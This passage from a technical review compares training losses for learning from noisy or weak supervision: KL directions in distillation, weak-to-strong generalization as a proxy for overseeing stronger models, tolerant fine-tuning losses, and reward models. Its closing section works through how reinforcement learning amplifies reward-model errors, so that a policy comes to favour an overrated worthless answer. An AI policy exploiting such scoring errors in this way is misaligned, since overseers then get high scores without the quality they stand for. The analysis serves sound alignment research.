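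Reverse KL is ahead in every row, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Wu and colleagues called their own gaps minor, so part of the dispute is about how to describe similar numbers. Luong and colleagues also found a drawback to reverse KL. In their comparison of fidelity and diversity, the student's average confidence was 0.75 after forward KL and 0.91 after reverse KL. The reverse KL student was more confident than the teacher, and its answers used fewer distinct word pairs.

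That confidence may explain some of the lead. Luong and colleagues drew answers at random from the student's distribution, and a narrower distribution produces unlikely words less often, which helps the student match a reference. The ranking reverses when students are measured by log loss on real text, where lower is better. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained a 546-million-parameter student and reports a loss of 2.42 after forward KL and 2.70 after reverse KL. Log loss favours forward KL, which heavily penalises a student for ruling out words that the teacher might use.

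Zucchet and Linderman's analysis reconciles most of this. When the student is close to the teacher and able to match it, the gradients of the two divergences are nearly identical, so Wu and colleagues are right about the optimum. The divergences produce different students when the student is too small to match the teacher or starts too far from it, as is usual in distillation. None of these comparisons tests tolerance of mistakes, because the teachers were better than their students and a student could score well by imitating good answers. A student that concentrates on a good teacher's most probable answers can do well even if the same method would make it copy a poor teacher's most probable mistakes.

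### When the target itself is wrong

Maximising the RLHF objective from the opening section, which rewards the policy and penalises it for drifting from a reference copy, is also equivalent to minimising a reverse KL from the policy to a target. The target is the best policy given in that section, which is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Many researchers have blamed this mode-seeking direction for the narrow range of answers that RLHF-trained models give.

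GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target is often narrow to begin with. If two answers are equally likely under the reference copy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target favours the better-rewarded one by a factor of e^100 when β is 0.001, a value they describe as common. If the rewards are equal, the target keeps the reference copy's preference. A flexible policy that matches this target perfectly will lack variety, whichever divergence it minimises. Switching the drift penalty to forward KL changes the target's formula, but the new target can be just as narrow.

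The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the reward. In one of their simulations, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and an unfamiliar one had a reward of 1, and the reference copy gave the familiar answer about seven times the probability of the unfamiliar one. The target favours the unfamiliar answer only when β is below 0.13. If the reward of 1 were an error, a policy with a β that low would learn to favour the overrated answer by matching its target correctly. Measuring the distance to the target in the other direction doesn't remove the error, because the error is in the target itself.

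## Does the choice of divergence help a strong model learn from a weak supervisor?

In small language models, reverse KL has usually trained a slightly better student than forward KL. A theorem supports reverse KL, but it requires a condition that an ordinary output layer doesn't meet, and the advantage was smaller in the better of the two model families tested. A loss that lets the student override the supervisor's labels produced a much larger gain.

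### Training on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable model, the student, on labels from a less capable one, the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues proposed it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The hope is that the larger model can already do the task after pretraining, so the labels only have to show which task is wanted.

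Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap between them, and a student that copies all the teacher's mistakes has recovered none of it.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles, the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and 22 language benchmarks converted to two-choice questions. With ordinary log loss, students nearly always beat their teachers. When the smallest teacher supervised the largest student, the student recovered about 25% of the gap on the median language benchmark. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

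The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about five more points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Noisy labels are less reliable for choosing when to stop here than with uniform flips, because a weak model's mistakes follow patterns. On the language benchmarks, stopping based on agreement with the teacher recovered ten points less of the gap than stopping based on correct labels.

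### A loss that lets the student overrule the teacher

To reduce this copying, Burns and colleagues added a second term to log loss:

(1 − α) · CE(s, p) + α · CE(h, p)

Here s is the teacher's probability for the first answer, p is the student's, and h is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE(target, prediction) is cross-entropy, which is log loss with a probability as its target. Cross-entropy is a straight-line function of the target, so the sum is the same as ordinary log loss with the target

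(1 − α) · s + α · h

Suppose the teacher gives the first answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Log loss pulls the student towards 0.3. If the student's probability is instead rounded to 1 and given a weight of α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its answer. When the rounding threshold is ½ and α is at least ½, the target never falls on the teacher's side of ½ if the two disagree. A label can then lower the student's confidence, but it can reverse an answer only indirectly, through other examples with shared features.

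The teacher's labels count most at the start, because α rises from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. For the largest students, it passes ½ about 13% of the way through training. Burns and colleagues also adjust the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounds up and half rounds down. This keeps the student from drifting towards the same answer for everything, but it assumes that both answers are equally common.

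Like the tolerant losses, the confidence loss reduces the weight of labels that contradict the student. If the student has a margin of −4 on a firm label, log loss gives the label a weight of 0.98, and the confidence loss with α = 0.75 gives it 0.23. The confidence loss also reduces the weight of correct labels that contradict the student, so it should help most when the student is right much more often than the teacher.

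The results fit that expectation. For the smallest teacher and largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than log loss. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues had the most success when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which reply people had preferred. This recovered another 10 to 20 points of the gap without changing how the loss treats labels.

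The confidence loss also depends on the teacher's mistakes being hard for the student to predict. In one test, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct" or "incorrect", so that the student could copy the teacher by reading the verdict. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2% with log loss, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

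Overruling the teacher can also keep the student from learning what the training was meant to teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested an approximation of the method on GPT-4o-mini, because outsiders can't change that model's loss. Each training question appeared with two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the student itself. Accuracy improved, but the student picked up less of the style the teacher was supposed to pass on. When the teacher has information that the student lacks, such as what people want, a confident student may not learn it.

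Burns and colleagues also tried generalized cross-entropy, the compromise between log loss and mean absolute error, and found no improvement over log loss, though they didn't tune it fully. The result is still a reason to be cautious about applying the theory of random flips here, since a weak model's mistakes depend on the example.

### The reverse-KL theorem

Yao, Yang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions reverse KL guarantees an improvement:

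KL(truth ‖ student) ≤ KL(truth ‖ teacher) − KL(student ‖ teacher)

The first two terms measure error, and each equals the expected log loss on clean labels minus a constant. The last term is the disagreement between the student and teacher that remains after training. The student's error is therefore at most the teacher's error minus this disagreement.

The proof is geometric. Picture everything the student could learn as a region, with the teacher as a point outside it. Training moves from the teacher to the nearest point of the region, which is called a projection. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. In that case, the line from the projection to the teacher makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from the projection to any other point of the region. If the truth lies in the region, Pythagoras's theorem gives

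(truth to teacher)² ≥ (truth to student)² + (student to teacher)²

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved this version for squared loss in 2024. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) restates their result under the assumptions that the student trains only a final layer on top of a fixed internal representation and that some final layer reproduces the truth exactly. The same inequality holds for KL, even though KL isn't a distance, when training minimises over the first of its two arguments, as it does with reverse KL.

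Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) independently reached the same result in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. Their proof covers all Bregman divergences, which include squared distance and KL.

The earlier example with labels of 0.99 and 0.20 shows what the theorem does and doesn't guarantee. The student had to assign the same probability to both comparisons, so its options formed a convex set. It ended up at 0.83 with reverse KL and 0.595 with forward KL. The table gives the average error, KL(truth ‖ model), for two possible true probabilities.

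| True probability of a | Teacher's error | Student's error, reverse KL | Student's error, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The disagreement under reverse KL is 0.63, and subtracting it from the teacher's error gives the student's error in both rows. But the theorem compares the student only with its teacher, so it doesn't rule out a better student trained another way. When the true probability is 0.4, the forward-KL student has a sixth of the reverse-KL student's error, even though the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

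Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that a lower error doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. In the second row, reply b is better in both comparisons. The teacher gets one of them right, while both students prefer reply a each time and get neither right.

Yao, Yang and colleagues extend the result to reverse cross-entropy, but when there are two possible answers, the extended bound is never below log 2, or about 0.69. A model that always gives each answer a probability of 50% has that same log loss, so the bound can't show that a student does better than guessing.

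### Does an ordinary output layer meet the condition?

Yao, Yang and colleagues justify the convexity condition by noting that it covers linear functions, which resemble the final layer of a network. But the theorem is about the probabilities that a classifier or reward model produces by passing the linear score through a sigmoid, or a softmax when there are more than two answers.

For example, suppose the final layer has one input feature, x. One possible student predicts σ(4x), and another predicts ½ everywhere. Their average is 0.50 at x = 0, 0.74 at x = 1 and 0.75 at x = 2. A single sigmoid layer that matches the first two values must give 0.89 at x = 2, so training could not produce a student that predicts the average. The set of possible students therefore isn't convex, and the proof doesn't apply. Mulgund and Pabbaraju state that the set of probabilities usually isn't convex, even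 though the set of log-odds is.

The remedy is to train k output layers at once and use a weighted average of their probabilities. With enough layers, such averages come close to filling in the missing points. The guarantee then holds with an extra error term proportional to 1/√k, so halving the term takes four times as many layers. The guarantee still requires that some single layer can represent the truth and that the predictions are not too extreme.

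An ordinary sigmoid layer does have a guarantee of its own, and it belongs to forward KL. At the minimum of log loss, the average of (s − p) multiplied by any feature is zero. If a final layer can represent the truth, then the difference between the student's log-odds and the true log-odds is a weighted sum of those features, so the average of (s − p) multiplied by this difference is zero as well. Writing out the divergences turns that into

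KL(student ‖ truth) = KL(teacher ‖ truth) − KL(teacher ‖ student)

Under the guarantee for forward KL, the student also beats the teacher by the amount of their disagreement, but error is measured in the opposite direction. That measure is less useful because it is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to an answer whose true probability is zero. Even so, the theory gives no general reason to prefer reverse KL, because its guarantee fits a model that averages probabilities. Most networks instead add up log-odds in their last layer, which fits the guarantee for forward KL.

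In both guarantees, the student's entire gain comes from not fully copying its teacher. If the teacher lies inside the student's region, training reproduces the teacher and the disagreement is zero. Yao, Xu and colleagues prove a related limit for f-divergences in general, without the convexity condition. The student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so a student that fits the teacher's labels perfectly has the same error as the teacher.

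This limit matters only when the strong model copies the weak supervisor almost perfectly. The constant in the version that Yao, Yang and colleagues prove for KL is √2 divided by the smallest probability a model assigns. That probability was 0.001 in their experiments, so the constant was about 1,400.

In practice, strong students seem to rarely copy a weak teacher perfectly. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to imitate those mistakes.

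### Reverse KL against forward KL

Yao, Yang and colleagues compared the losses on two preference datasets, the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH data and CAI-Harmless, which covers harmlessness. They used 4,000 correctly labeled pairs to train each teacher, 4,000 more for the teacher to label, and another 4,000 for testing. Four sizes of GPT-2 gave six teacher–student pairs, which they tested on both datasets for 12 combinations. They repeated the comparison with four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and averaged every result over three runs.

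| Result | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse losses ahead of forward losses | 12 of 12 for reverse KL | 7 of 12 |
| Student at least matches its teacher with reverse losses | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The GPT-2 result is unlikely to be chance, even though the 12 combinations share data and teachers. The Pythia result, seven out of 12, is about what coin tosses would give. Yao, Yang and colleagues suggest that Pythia models are better teachers, with less noise in the probabilities of the answers they don't favour, which leaves reverse KL less to correct. But these comparisons have only two answers, whose probabilities sum to one, so a teacher has no separate set of minor probabilities that could be noisy.

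Reverse KL may lead partly because an undecided student learns confident labels faster under it. Each student made one pass through its 4,000 pairs in batches of 16, for 250 updates, and every loss used the same learning rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each loss would show how much the faster start matters.

Favouring confident labels has also had limited success elsewhere. When Burns and colleagues trained students only on the 5% to 20% of examples where the teacher was most confident, the students improved if the labels were about 60% accurate. The benefit disappeared once accuracy reached 70% to 80%, even though the teachers' confidence generally matched their accuracy, which is when reverse KL should work best. Unlike reverse KL, this method discards the other examples, so the two could still produce different results.

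Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their averaged layers, with k = 100, on four language datasets and two image datasets. The student always had a lower loss than its teacher, and larger students disagreed with the teacher more and had lower losses. Under the theorem, the disagreement should be no bigger than the gain, but it was bigger in these tests, mainly because even the best available student couldn't represent the truth exactly. The results support the link between disagreement and gain, but they don't show that reverse KL is a better choice than ordinary log loss, a comparison the paper left for later work.

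They also left out the HH data because no model seemed to do better than guessing on it in OpenAI's published replication. Half of Yao, Yang and colleagues' combinations use that data.

### Adding random flips to the teacher's labels

Yao, Xu and colleagues compared six f-divergences and log loss using the same two datasets and the GPT-2 models. They then inverted a share of the teacher's labels, so that a probability of 0.9 became 0.1. These flips were in addition to the teacher's own mistakes.

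When no labels were deliberately flipped, reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence (the sum of forward and reverse KL) were the most likely to beat log loss. When 10% to 40% of the labels were flipped, squared Hellinger performed best, sometimes beating the next-best loss by up to three percentage points. On hard labels, squared Hellinger is a form of generalized cross-entropy, which also handles random flips well, but Burns and colleagues found that generalized cross-entropy gave no improvement on a weak model's real mistakes.

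Tolerance can't fully explain the results, though. Pearson χ² beat log loss in many of the noisy settings, although it gives more weight than log loss to labels the model rejects. The divergences also lead to similar optimal predictions. If the teacher gives a reply a probability of 0.9 and 40% of such labels are inverted, the best-fitting model predicts 0.58 with forward KL, 0.60 with squared Hellinger and 0.61 with reverse KL. All three rank the same reply first, so the differences in accuracy must come from finite data and how training proceeds.

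With 50% of labels inverted, Yao, Xu and colleagues report gains of up to eight points over log loss and describe them as robustness to extreme noise. But binary labels carry no information at that rate, so any accuracy other than 50% must come from the starting model or from chance variation in which labels were inverted.

On CAI-Harmless, accuracy was below chance (50%) with every loss, ranging from 26% to 45%. On HH, it ranged from 48% to 60%. When GPT-2 Medium supervised GPT-2 XL, squared Hellinger gave the accuracy furthest from 50% on both datasets. Of the seven losses, it had the highest accuracy on HH, 58.5%, and the lowest on CAI-Harmless, 26.4%.

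Adding the confidence term to the losses reduced the differences between them. Reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence still did slightly better than log loss in most settings without added flips, and squared Hellinger's advantage shrank. In a separate test on CAI-Harmless, Yao, Yang and colleagues found that the confidence term worked better with reverse cross-entropy than with log loss. The term itself helped only a little, as expected with students this small.

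### Does the advantage survive in larger models?

The largest student in these comparisons of divergences was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Yao, Yang and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to larger models. The drop from 12 wins with GPT-2 to 7 with Pythia is a reason to doubt that it does, since the Pythia models performed better when trained on correct labels.

A test by the research group EleutherAI is closer to current practice, though it didn't include reverse KL. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 21 informative language datasets. With a standard recipe, the student beat its teacher on all 21, but none of three changes to log loss was convincingly better. One penalised uncertain predictions, and another skipped examples on which the student was already confident.

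The third, the auxiliary confidence loss, beat log loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the gains were small and uneven enough that chance could explain them (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit with supervisors and students of roughly these sizes, and that the loss may matter more for larger students.

Other ways of trusting the student more did no better. EleutherAI removed the 10% of labels that conflicted most with simple classifiers built on the student's internal representation, but this did worse than ordinary training. Having the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels brought no consistent gain. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, which would leave little for any loss to add.

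## Do tolerant losses help when the feedback is written demonstrations?

When supervisors write answers instead of judging them, losses that give unlikely words less weight have worked well on subjects the base model has already learned and badly on subjects that are new to it. But most of the tests used ordinary demonstrations, and the few that used demonstrations with known mistakes gave conflicting results on whether these losses tolerate errors better than log loss.

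### Learning from a written answer

A demonstration is a question with a complete answer, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce that answer. At each position, the model sees the question and the answer so far, then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss adds up the log losses of the tokens the supervisor wrote:

−Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the question and y_t is the token at position t.

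This sum has no upper limit, so one implausible token can make up much of it. Suppose the model gives 99 tokens of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9 each, and gives the remaining token, a mistake, a probability of 0.0001. The mistake then accounts for 47% of the loss. Its share of the gradient is smaller, because the gradient on a token's own score has size 1 − p, which can't exceed 1. Even so, the mistaken token's gradient is ten times as large as any other token's.

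### Dropping the answers with the highest loss

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) proposed an early remedy. It found that 35% of 300 sampled headlines from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs news text with headlines, contained facts missing from the text. For example, one headline about Microsoft software added the word "Thursday". A model can only make such headlines likely if it also invents days for other articles. The headlines with added facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest.

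Loss truncation uses this difference to filter the data during training. The model first trains on everything with log loss, because early losses are little help in identifying flawed examples and the model can learn fluent English even from a flawed headline. The method then estimates a cutoff from the losses of the last 10,000 examples and skips any example whose loss exceeds it. Kang and Hashimoto set the cutoff to drop 60% of the headlines.

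They justify the method through total variation, the divergence whose loss for a single label is 1 − p. Total variation also measures how well an ideal judge could tell the model's text from the supervisor's. It is 0 if the judge can only guess and 1 if the judge is always right. A small share of bad references can change it only slightly, but it is hard to minimise directly for text. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

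(total variation)² ≤ ½ · KL(kept data ‖ model) + 2c + c²

where c is the share of the data that training drops. Suppose a model reproduces 90% of the references perfectly and never produces the other 10%. The forward KL to the full data is infinite, the total variation is 0.10, and the bound with c = 0.1 gives 0.46. The bound becomes useless once c exceeds 0.41, because its right-hand side is then above 1, the highest possible value. It therefore doesn't explain the results at c = 0.6.

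Truncation raised the headlines' quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 but lowered their diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88, on scales where higher is better. Crowdworkers rated factual accuracy at 3.79 for the truncated model, 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for the best log-loss baseline. In the accuracy test, though, the truncated model also discarded the nine-tenths of its headlines to which it assigned the lowest probability. The log-loss baselines used other ways of choosing words, so the filter may account for some of the gain.

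Truncation fails when flawed references don't have a high loss. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested it on five datasets for summarising or simplifying text. They measured the share of outputs that contained a name, date or number absent from the source. Truncation lowered this share from 69% to 43% on medical abstracts, but only from 77% to 73% on BBC news. After one pass through the BBC data, the average loss was 0.049 for flawed references and 0.043 for sound ones, too close for a cutoff to separate them.

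Some of the medical summaries contained the stock phrase "The evidence is current to", followed by a date that the source didn't give. Models learned the phrase and filled in wrong dates. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, checking the references against the source worked much better than checking their loss. Removing sentences with unsupported names, dates or numbers cut the share of flawed outputs to 32%, compared with 59% for truncation.

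### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

Loss truncation discards whole answers, but most of the tokens in a flawed answer may be fine. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, apply a tolerant loss to each token instead:

(1 − p^α) / α

This is the formula for generalized cross-entropy, except that α can exceed 1. The version with α = 1 is half of mean absolute error, and Li, Qiu and colleagues call it −p. They also test α = 10, which they call −p^10, and a thresholded log loss that skips every token the model gives a probability below 0.2.

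A token's pull on its own score is p^α · (1 − p), so −p multiplies the log-loss gradient by p:

| Loss | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Thresholded log loss | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| −p | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| −p^10 | almost 0 | 0.0005 | 0.035 |

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, had derived the same gradient as the loss −p by comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. If the model wrote its own answers and earned a reward of 1 only for matching the reference, a match would happen with probability p. Each match would therefore have to be weighted by 1/p for the average update to equal that of log loss. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's log loss by p to cancel this weight. Training treats the multiplier as a fixed number, because otherwise the loss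 would be −p log p, and minimizing it would push any token with a probability below 37% even lower.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't sample answers from the model, so it never multiplies a rare match by a huge factor of 1/p. This weakens Wu, Zhou and colleagues' argument that the factor makes ordinary fine-tuning unstable. Their results support their method better than this argument does.

### Is the reference wrong, or the model?

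Suppose someone writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, while the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01. The mistaken word has a pull of 0.99 under log loss and 0.0099 under −p. If the margin between the two answers changes at a rate equal to the pull, Sydney reaches 50% after 5.6 units of training time under log loss and 108 under −p. A short run with −p therefore leaves the model's correct answer almost unchanged.

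Now suppose the person correctly writes Canberra and the model favours Sydney. The probabilities are the same as before, so the pulls are too, and −p takes 19 times as long to correct the model. As with redescending losses for comparisons, a loss that ignores mistaken demonstrations also ignores those that would correct the model.

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that a weight of zero or more can shrink a token's update but can't reverse it. Under the −p loss, the model still moves towards Sydney, but more slowly.

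The weights can also depend on the model's uncertainty, which *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures with entropy. According to *PriFT* (2026), this method suppresses tokens where the model is confident in its prediction and keeps training on those where the model is uncertain. This protects an unlikely token that is one of many reasonable choices, but it can't separate the two Australian examples, because the model is equally confident in both.

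### What the base model already knows

Li, Qiu and colleagues tested these losses on 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. To estimate how much a model had already learned about a domain, they averaged the probabilities it assigned to the training tokens before fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy for two models. In the puzzles, the model must read words drawn with keyboard characters, and only exact answers count. The first two rows use a maths version of the Qwen model, and the last row uses the general version.

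| Domain | Average probability before training | Llama-3.1-8B, log loss | Llama-3.1-8B, −p | Qwen2.5 7B, log loss | Qwen2.5 7B, −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | about 0.8 | 6.5% | 10.6% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine | 0.5–0.6 | 47.2% | 45.9% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Puzzles | 0.01–0.07 | 1.3% | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

On maths, −p beat log loss by 4 to 16 points with all four models tested. On medicine, neither loss was consistently better. On the puzzles, models trained with −p never produced an exact answer, and Qwen's answers became less similar to the correct ones than before training.

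The same pattern held in two other domains. On programming, where the base model was already strong, −p scored 77.8% and log loss scored 74.7%. On questions in seven languages that the models had little ability in, including Wolof and Telugu, log loss beat −p by 4.6 points with Llama and 2.9 points with Qwen.

The failures occur because −p has a very small gradient on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Mean absolute error learns slowly at first on a hundred image categories for the same reason. A model that already gives most correct tokens a high probability avoids this problem.

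Li, Qiu and colleagues also varied α. Maths accuracy rose until α was about 1, then stayed level up to 10, so −p^10 was about as good as −p. Puzzle accuracy was highest at α = 0.1, the lowest value they tried, and fell quickly as α rose. On maths, thresholded log loss did about as well as −p, and most of the harm from log loss came from the least likely tenth of the tokens.

In a test of general instructions, judges preferred the −p model's answers to the log-loss model's 41% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 50% with 7 billion and 57% with 14 billion. Larger models usually know more, so this trend fits the idea that −p works better when a model already knows more. But the largest model's learning rate was also a fiftieth of the smallest one's, so size may not explain the whole trend.

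### Do the gains come from tolerating mistakes?

The maths gains came from training on NuminaMath, a large public collection of worked solutions, with no deliberately added errors. Wu, Zhou and colleagues found similar gains with dynamic fine-tuning on the same collection. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0%. On one set of olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%. Training on unlikely tokens in these solutions evidently did harm, but those tokens could be valid wording that differs from the model's own rather than mistakes.

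The sampling method may also have favoured −p on maths. Both groups sampled 16 answers per problem according to the model's probabilities. Training with −p pushes the probability of the most common choice towards 1, so sampling introduces fewer random errors. On medicine and the puzzles, Li, Qiu and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removes this advantage.

Li, Qiu and colleagues offer a proof, under simplified conditions, that −p reduces true error faster than log loss at the start of training if the base model is strong and the share of wrong reference tokens exceeds a threshold. With no wrong tokens, log loss is faster even for a strong model, because its gradient is larger on every token.

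Their one test with deliberately wrong labels used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that both base models already answered with over 80% accuracy:

| Model | Loss | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Log loss | 95.0% | 27.0% |
| | −p | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Log loss | 91.0% | 27.2% |
| | −p | 86.2% | 85.0% |

Under noise, −p did much better than log loss, but the result is hard to interpret. Li, Qiu and colleagues describe the added noise only as small, yet the model trained with log loss scored close to the 25% that guessing would achieve. A small share of random errors shouldn't lower the score that far, because most labels would still be correct. The errors may have followed a pattern, or training may have become unstable. The labels were also single choices, not written solutions.

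Results for written solutions are much less dramatic. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, then trained other models on only the correct solutions or only the incorrect ones. Training on incorrect solutions gave 97.7% of the maths accuracy of training on correct ones, and the gap was small under both log loss and −p. On science, coding and general questions, training on incorrect solutions instead of correct ones raised the average scores of two Qwen3 models by 0.4 and 1.6 points under log loss and lowered them by 0.9 and 1.0 points under −p. Log loss was therefore no less tolerant of mistakes than −p.

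Yu and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to reason step by step, which a solution can demonstrate even if it contains an arithmetic error. Incorrect solutions helped when correct ones were scarce. With only 512 correct solutions, adding five times as many incorrect ones raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%.

Other kinds of error do more damage. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) tested six types of deliberate error in worked solutions. With every type, accuracy after fine-tuning fell as the share of corrupted solutions grew. Corrupting the first equation did more harm than corrupting the last. Correct working followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, and wrong working followed by a correct answer did the least. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that language models tolerate many isolated slips but few logical errors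 that spoil every later step.

A loss that weights each token separately may discount only the start of such an error. If the first wrong number is unlikely, −p gives it little weight. But the model predicts the next steps with that number in its context, so steps that follow consistently from the mistake can be likely and keep most of their weight.

### Longer solutions and newer methods

Unlikely tokens matter more in long reasoning. Yu and colleagues compared −p and log loss by training models on solutions averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. −p did better on the shortest, which came from NuminaMath, as in the earlier studies. On the longest, −p's accuracy dropped steeply, while log loss continued to improve. These solutions often contained words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the writer checks a step or tries another approach. Yu and colleagues argue that −p undertrains such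 turning points, including the decision to stop. After training on the longest solutions, two of the −p models wrote more than 20,000 tokens on average, compared with about 13,000 and 14,000 under log loss. Both losses used the same learning rate, so a higher rate for −p might have narrowed the gap.

Three other papers from 2026 point to similar limits. In controlled tests on synthetic data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* found that dynamic fine-tuning could beat log loss when the examples were too hard for the amount of data available, but had trouble fitting highly complex data. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* examines why training on solutions that a reward model scores highly can make small models worse at maths, and checks the finding under both losses. *Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment* proposes blending the two losses because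 dynamic fine-tuning gives unlikely tokens too little gradient for the model to learn new concepts.

Li, He and colleagues keep log loss and adjust its effect afterwards. They fine-tune the model, freeze the resulting change, and train small gates that can shrink, enlarge or reverse parts of that change for each token. The gates are trained to make the model's predictions more certain, without using the labels again. On three models, average maths accuracy was 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than with dynamic fine-tuning. Their analysis also shows that if the model favours the wrong answer, making it more certain strengthens the parts of the change that support the mistake.

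## Does a tolerant reward-model loss protect the policy trained on it?

A tolerant loss protects the policy only partly. It can reduce the errors in a reward model, but reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake. A single overrated answer can undo the benefit of accurate scores everywhere else. How far the policy moves towards that answer depends mostly on the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which is chosen separately from the loss.

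### What a correct ranking guarantees

A mistaken click shifts the reward model's scores, and the policy trains only on those scores. Nishimori and colleagues prove that correctly ranked scores are enough for the policy to improve on its starting point. This supports using symmetric losses, even though they recover only the ranking.

Since the best policy is proportional to π_ref · w, where w = e^(r/β), the average true reward rises by

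Cov(true reward, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers. If the scores put the answers in their true order, better answers have a larger w, so the covariance is positive. The theorem needs only a starting policy that gives every answer some probability, and at least two answers of different quality. It doesn't say how large the improvement is, because that depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

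Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The table shows the best policy for three sets of scores that all rank the answers correctly.

| Scores for A, B and C | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 61% | 33% | 6% | 1.56 |
| 1.04, 0.52, 0 | 33% | 47% | 20% | 1.13 |
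| 2, 1.9, 0 | 23% | 75% | 2% | 1.21 |

Log loss produces the scores in the third row if annotators compare every pair equally often and 20% of the labels are flipped. These scores are about half the true rewards, so roughly halving β restores the policy in the second row.

The scores in the last row are harder to correct. A loss that recovers only the ranking does not rule them out, and they shift most of the probability to the second-best answer. Restoring A's lead over B would require a β of 0.05. Each extra point would then multiply an answer's odds by about 500 million, making any other mistake in the scores far more dangerous.

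### Why training amplifies the remaining errors

Another version of this example adds a fourth answer, D, which is worthless but has a score of 5. The starting policy gives D once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores the other three answers perfectly. With β = 0.5, training multiplies D's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, before rescaling. The new policy gives D 71% of the time, and the policy's average true reward is 0.45, lower than before training. The ranking theorem doesn't apply because the reward model ranks D above better answers.

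This reward model would look excellent in testing if the test comparisons came from the starting policy, because D would appear in only 0.2% of them. If the error came from one flipped label that the rest of the data contradicted, a tolerant loss might have prevented it. But a rare answer appears in few or no training comparisons, so its score depends largely on how the network generalises from other answers.

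The same thing happens on a smaller scale to every answer. If each score is the true reward plus an error, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref · e^(true reward/β) · e^(error/β)

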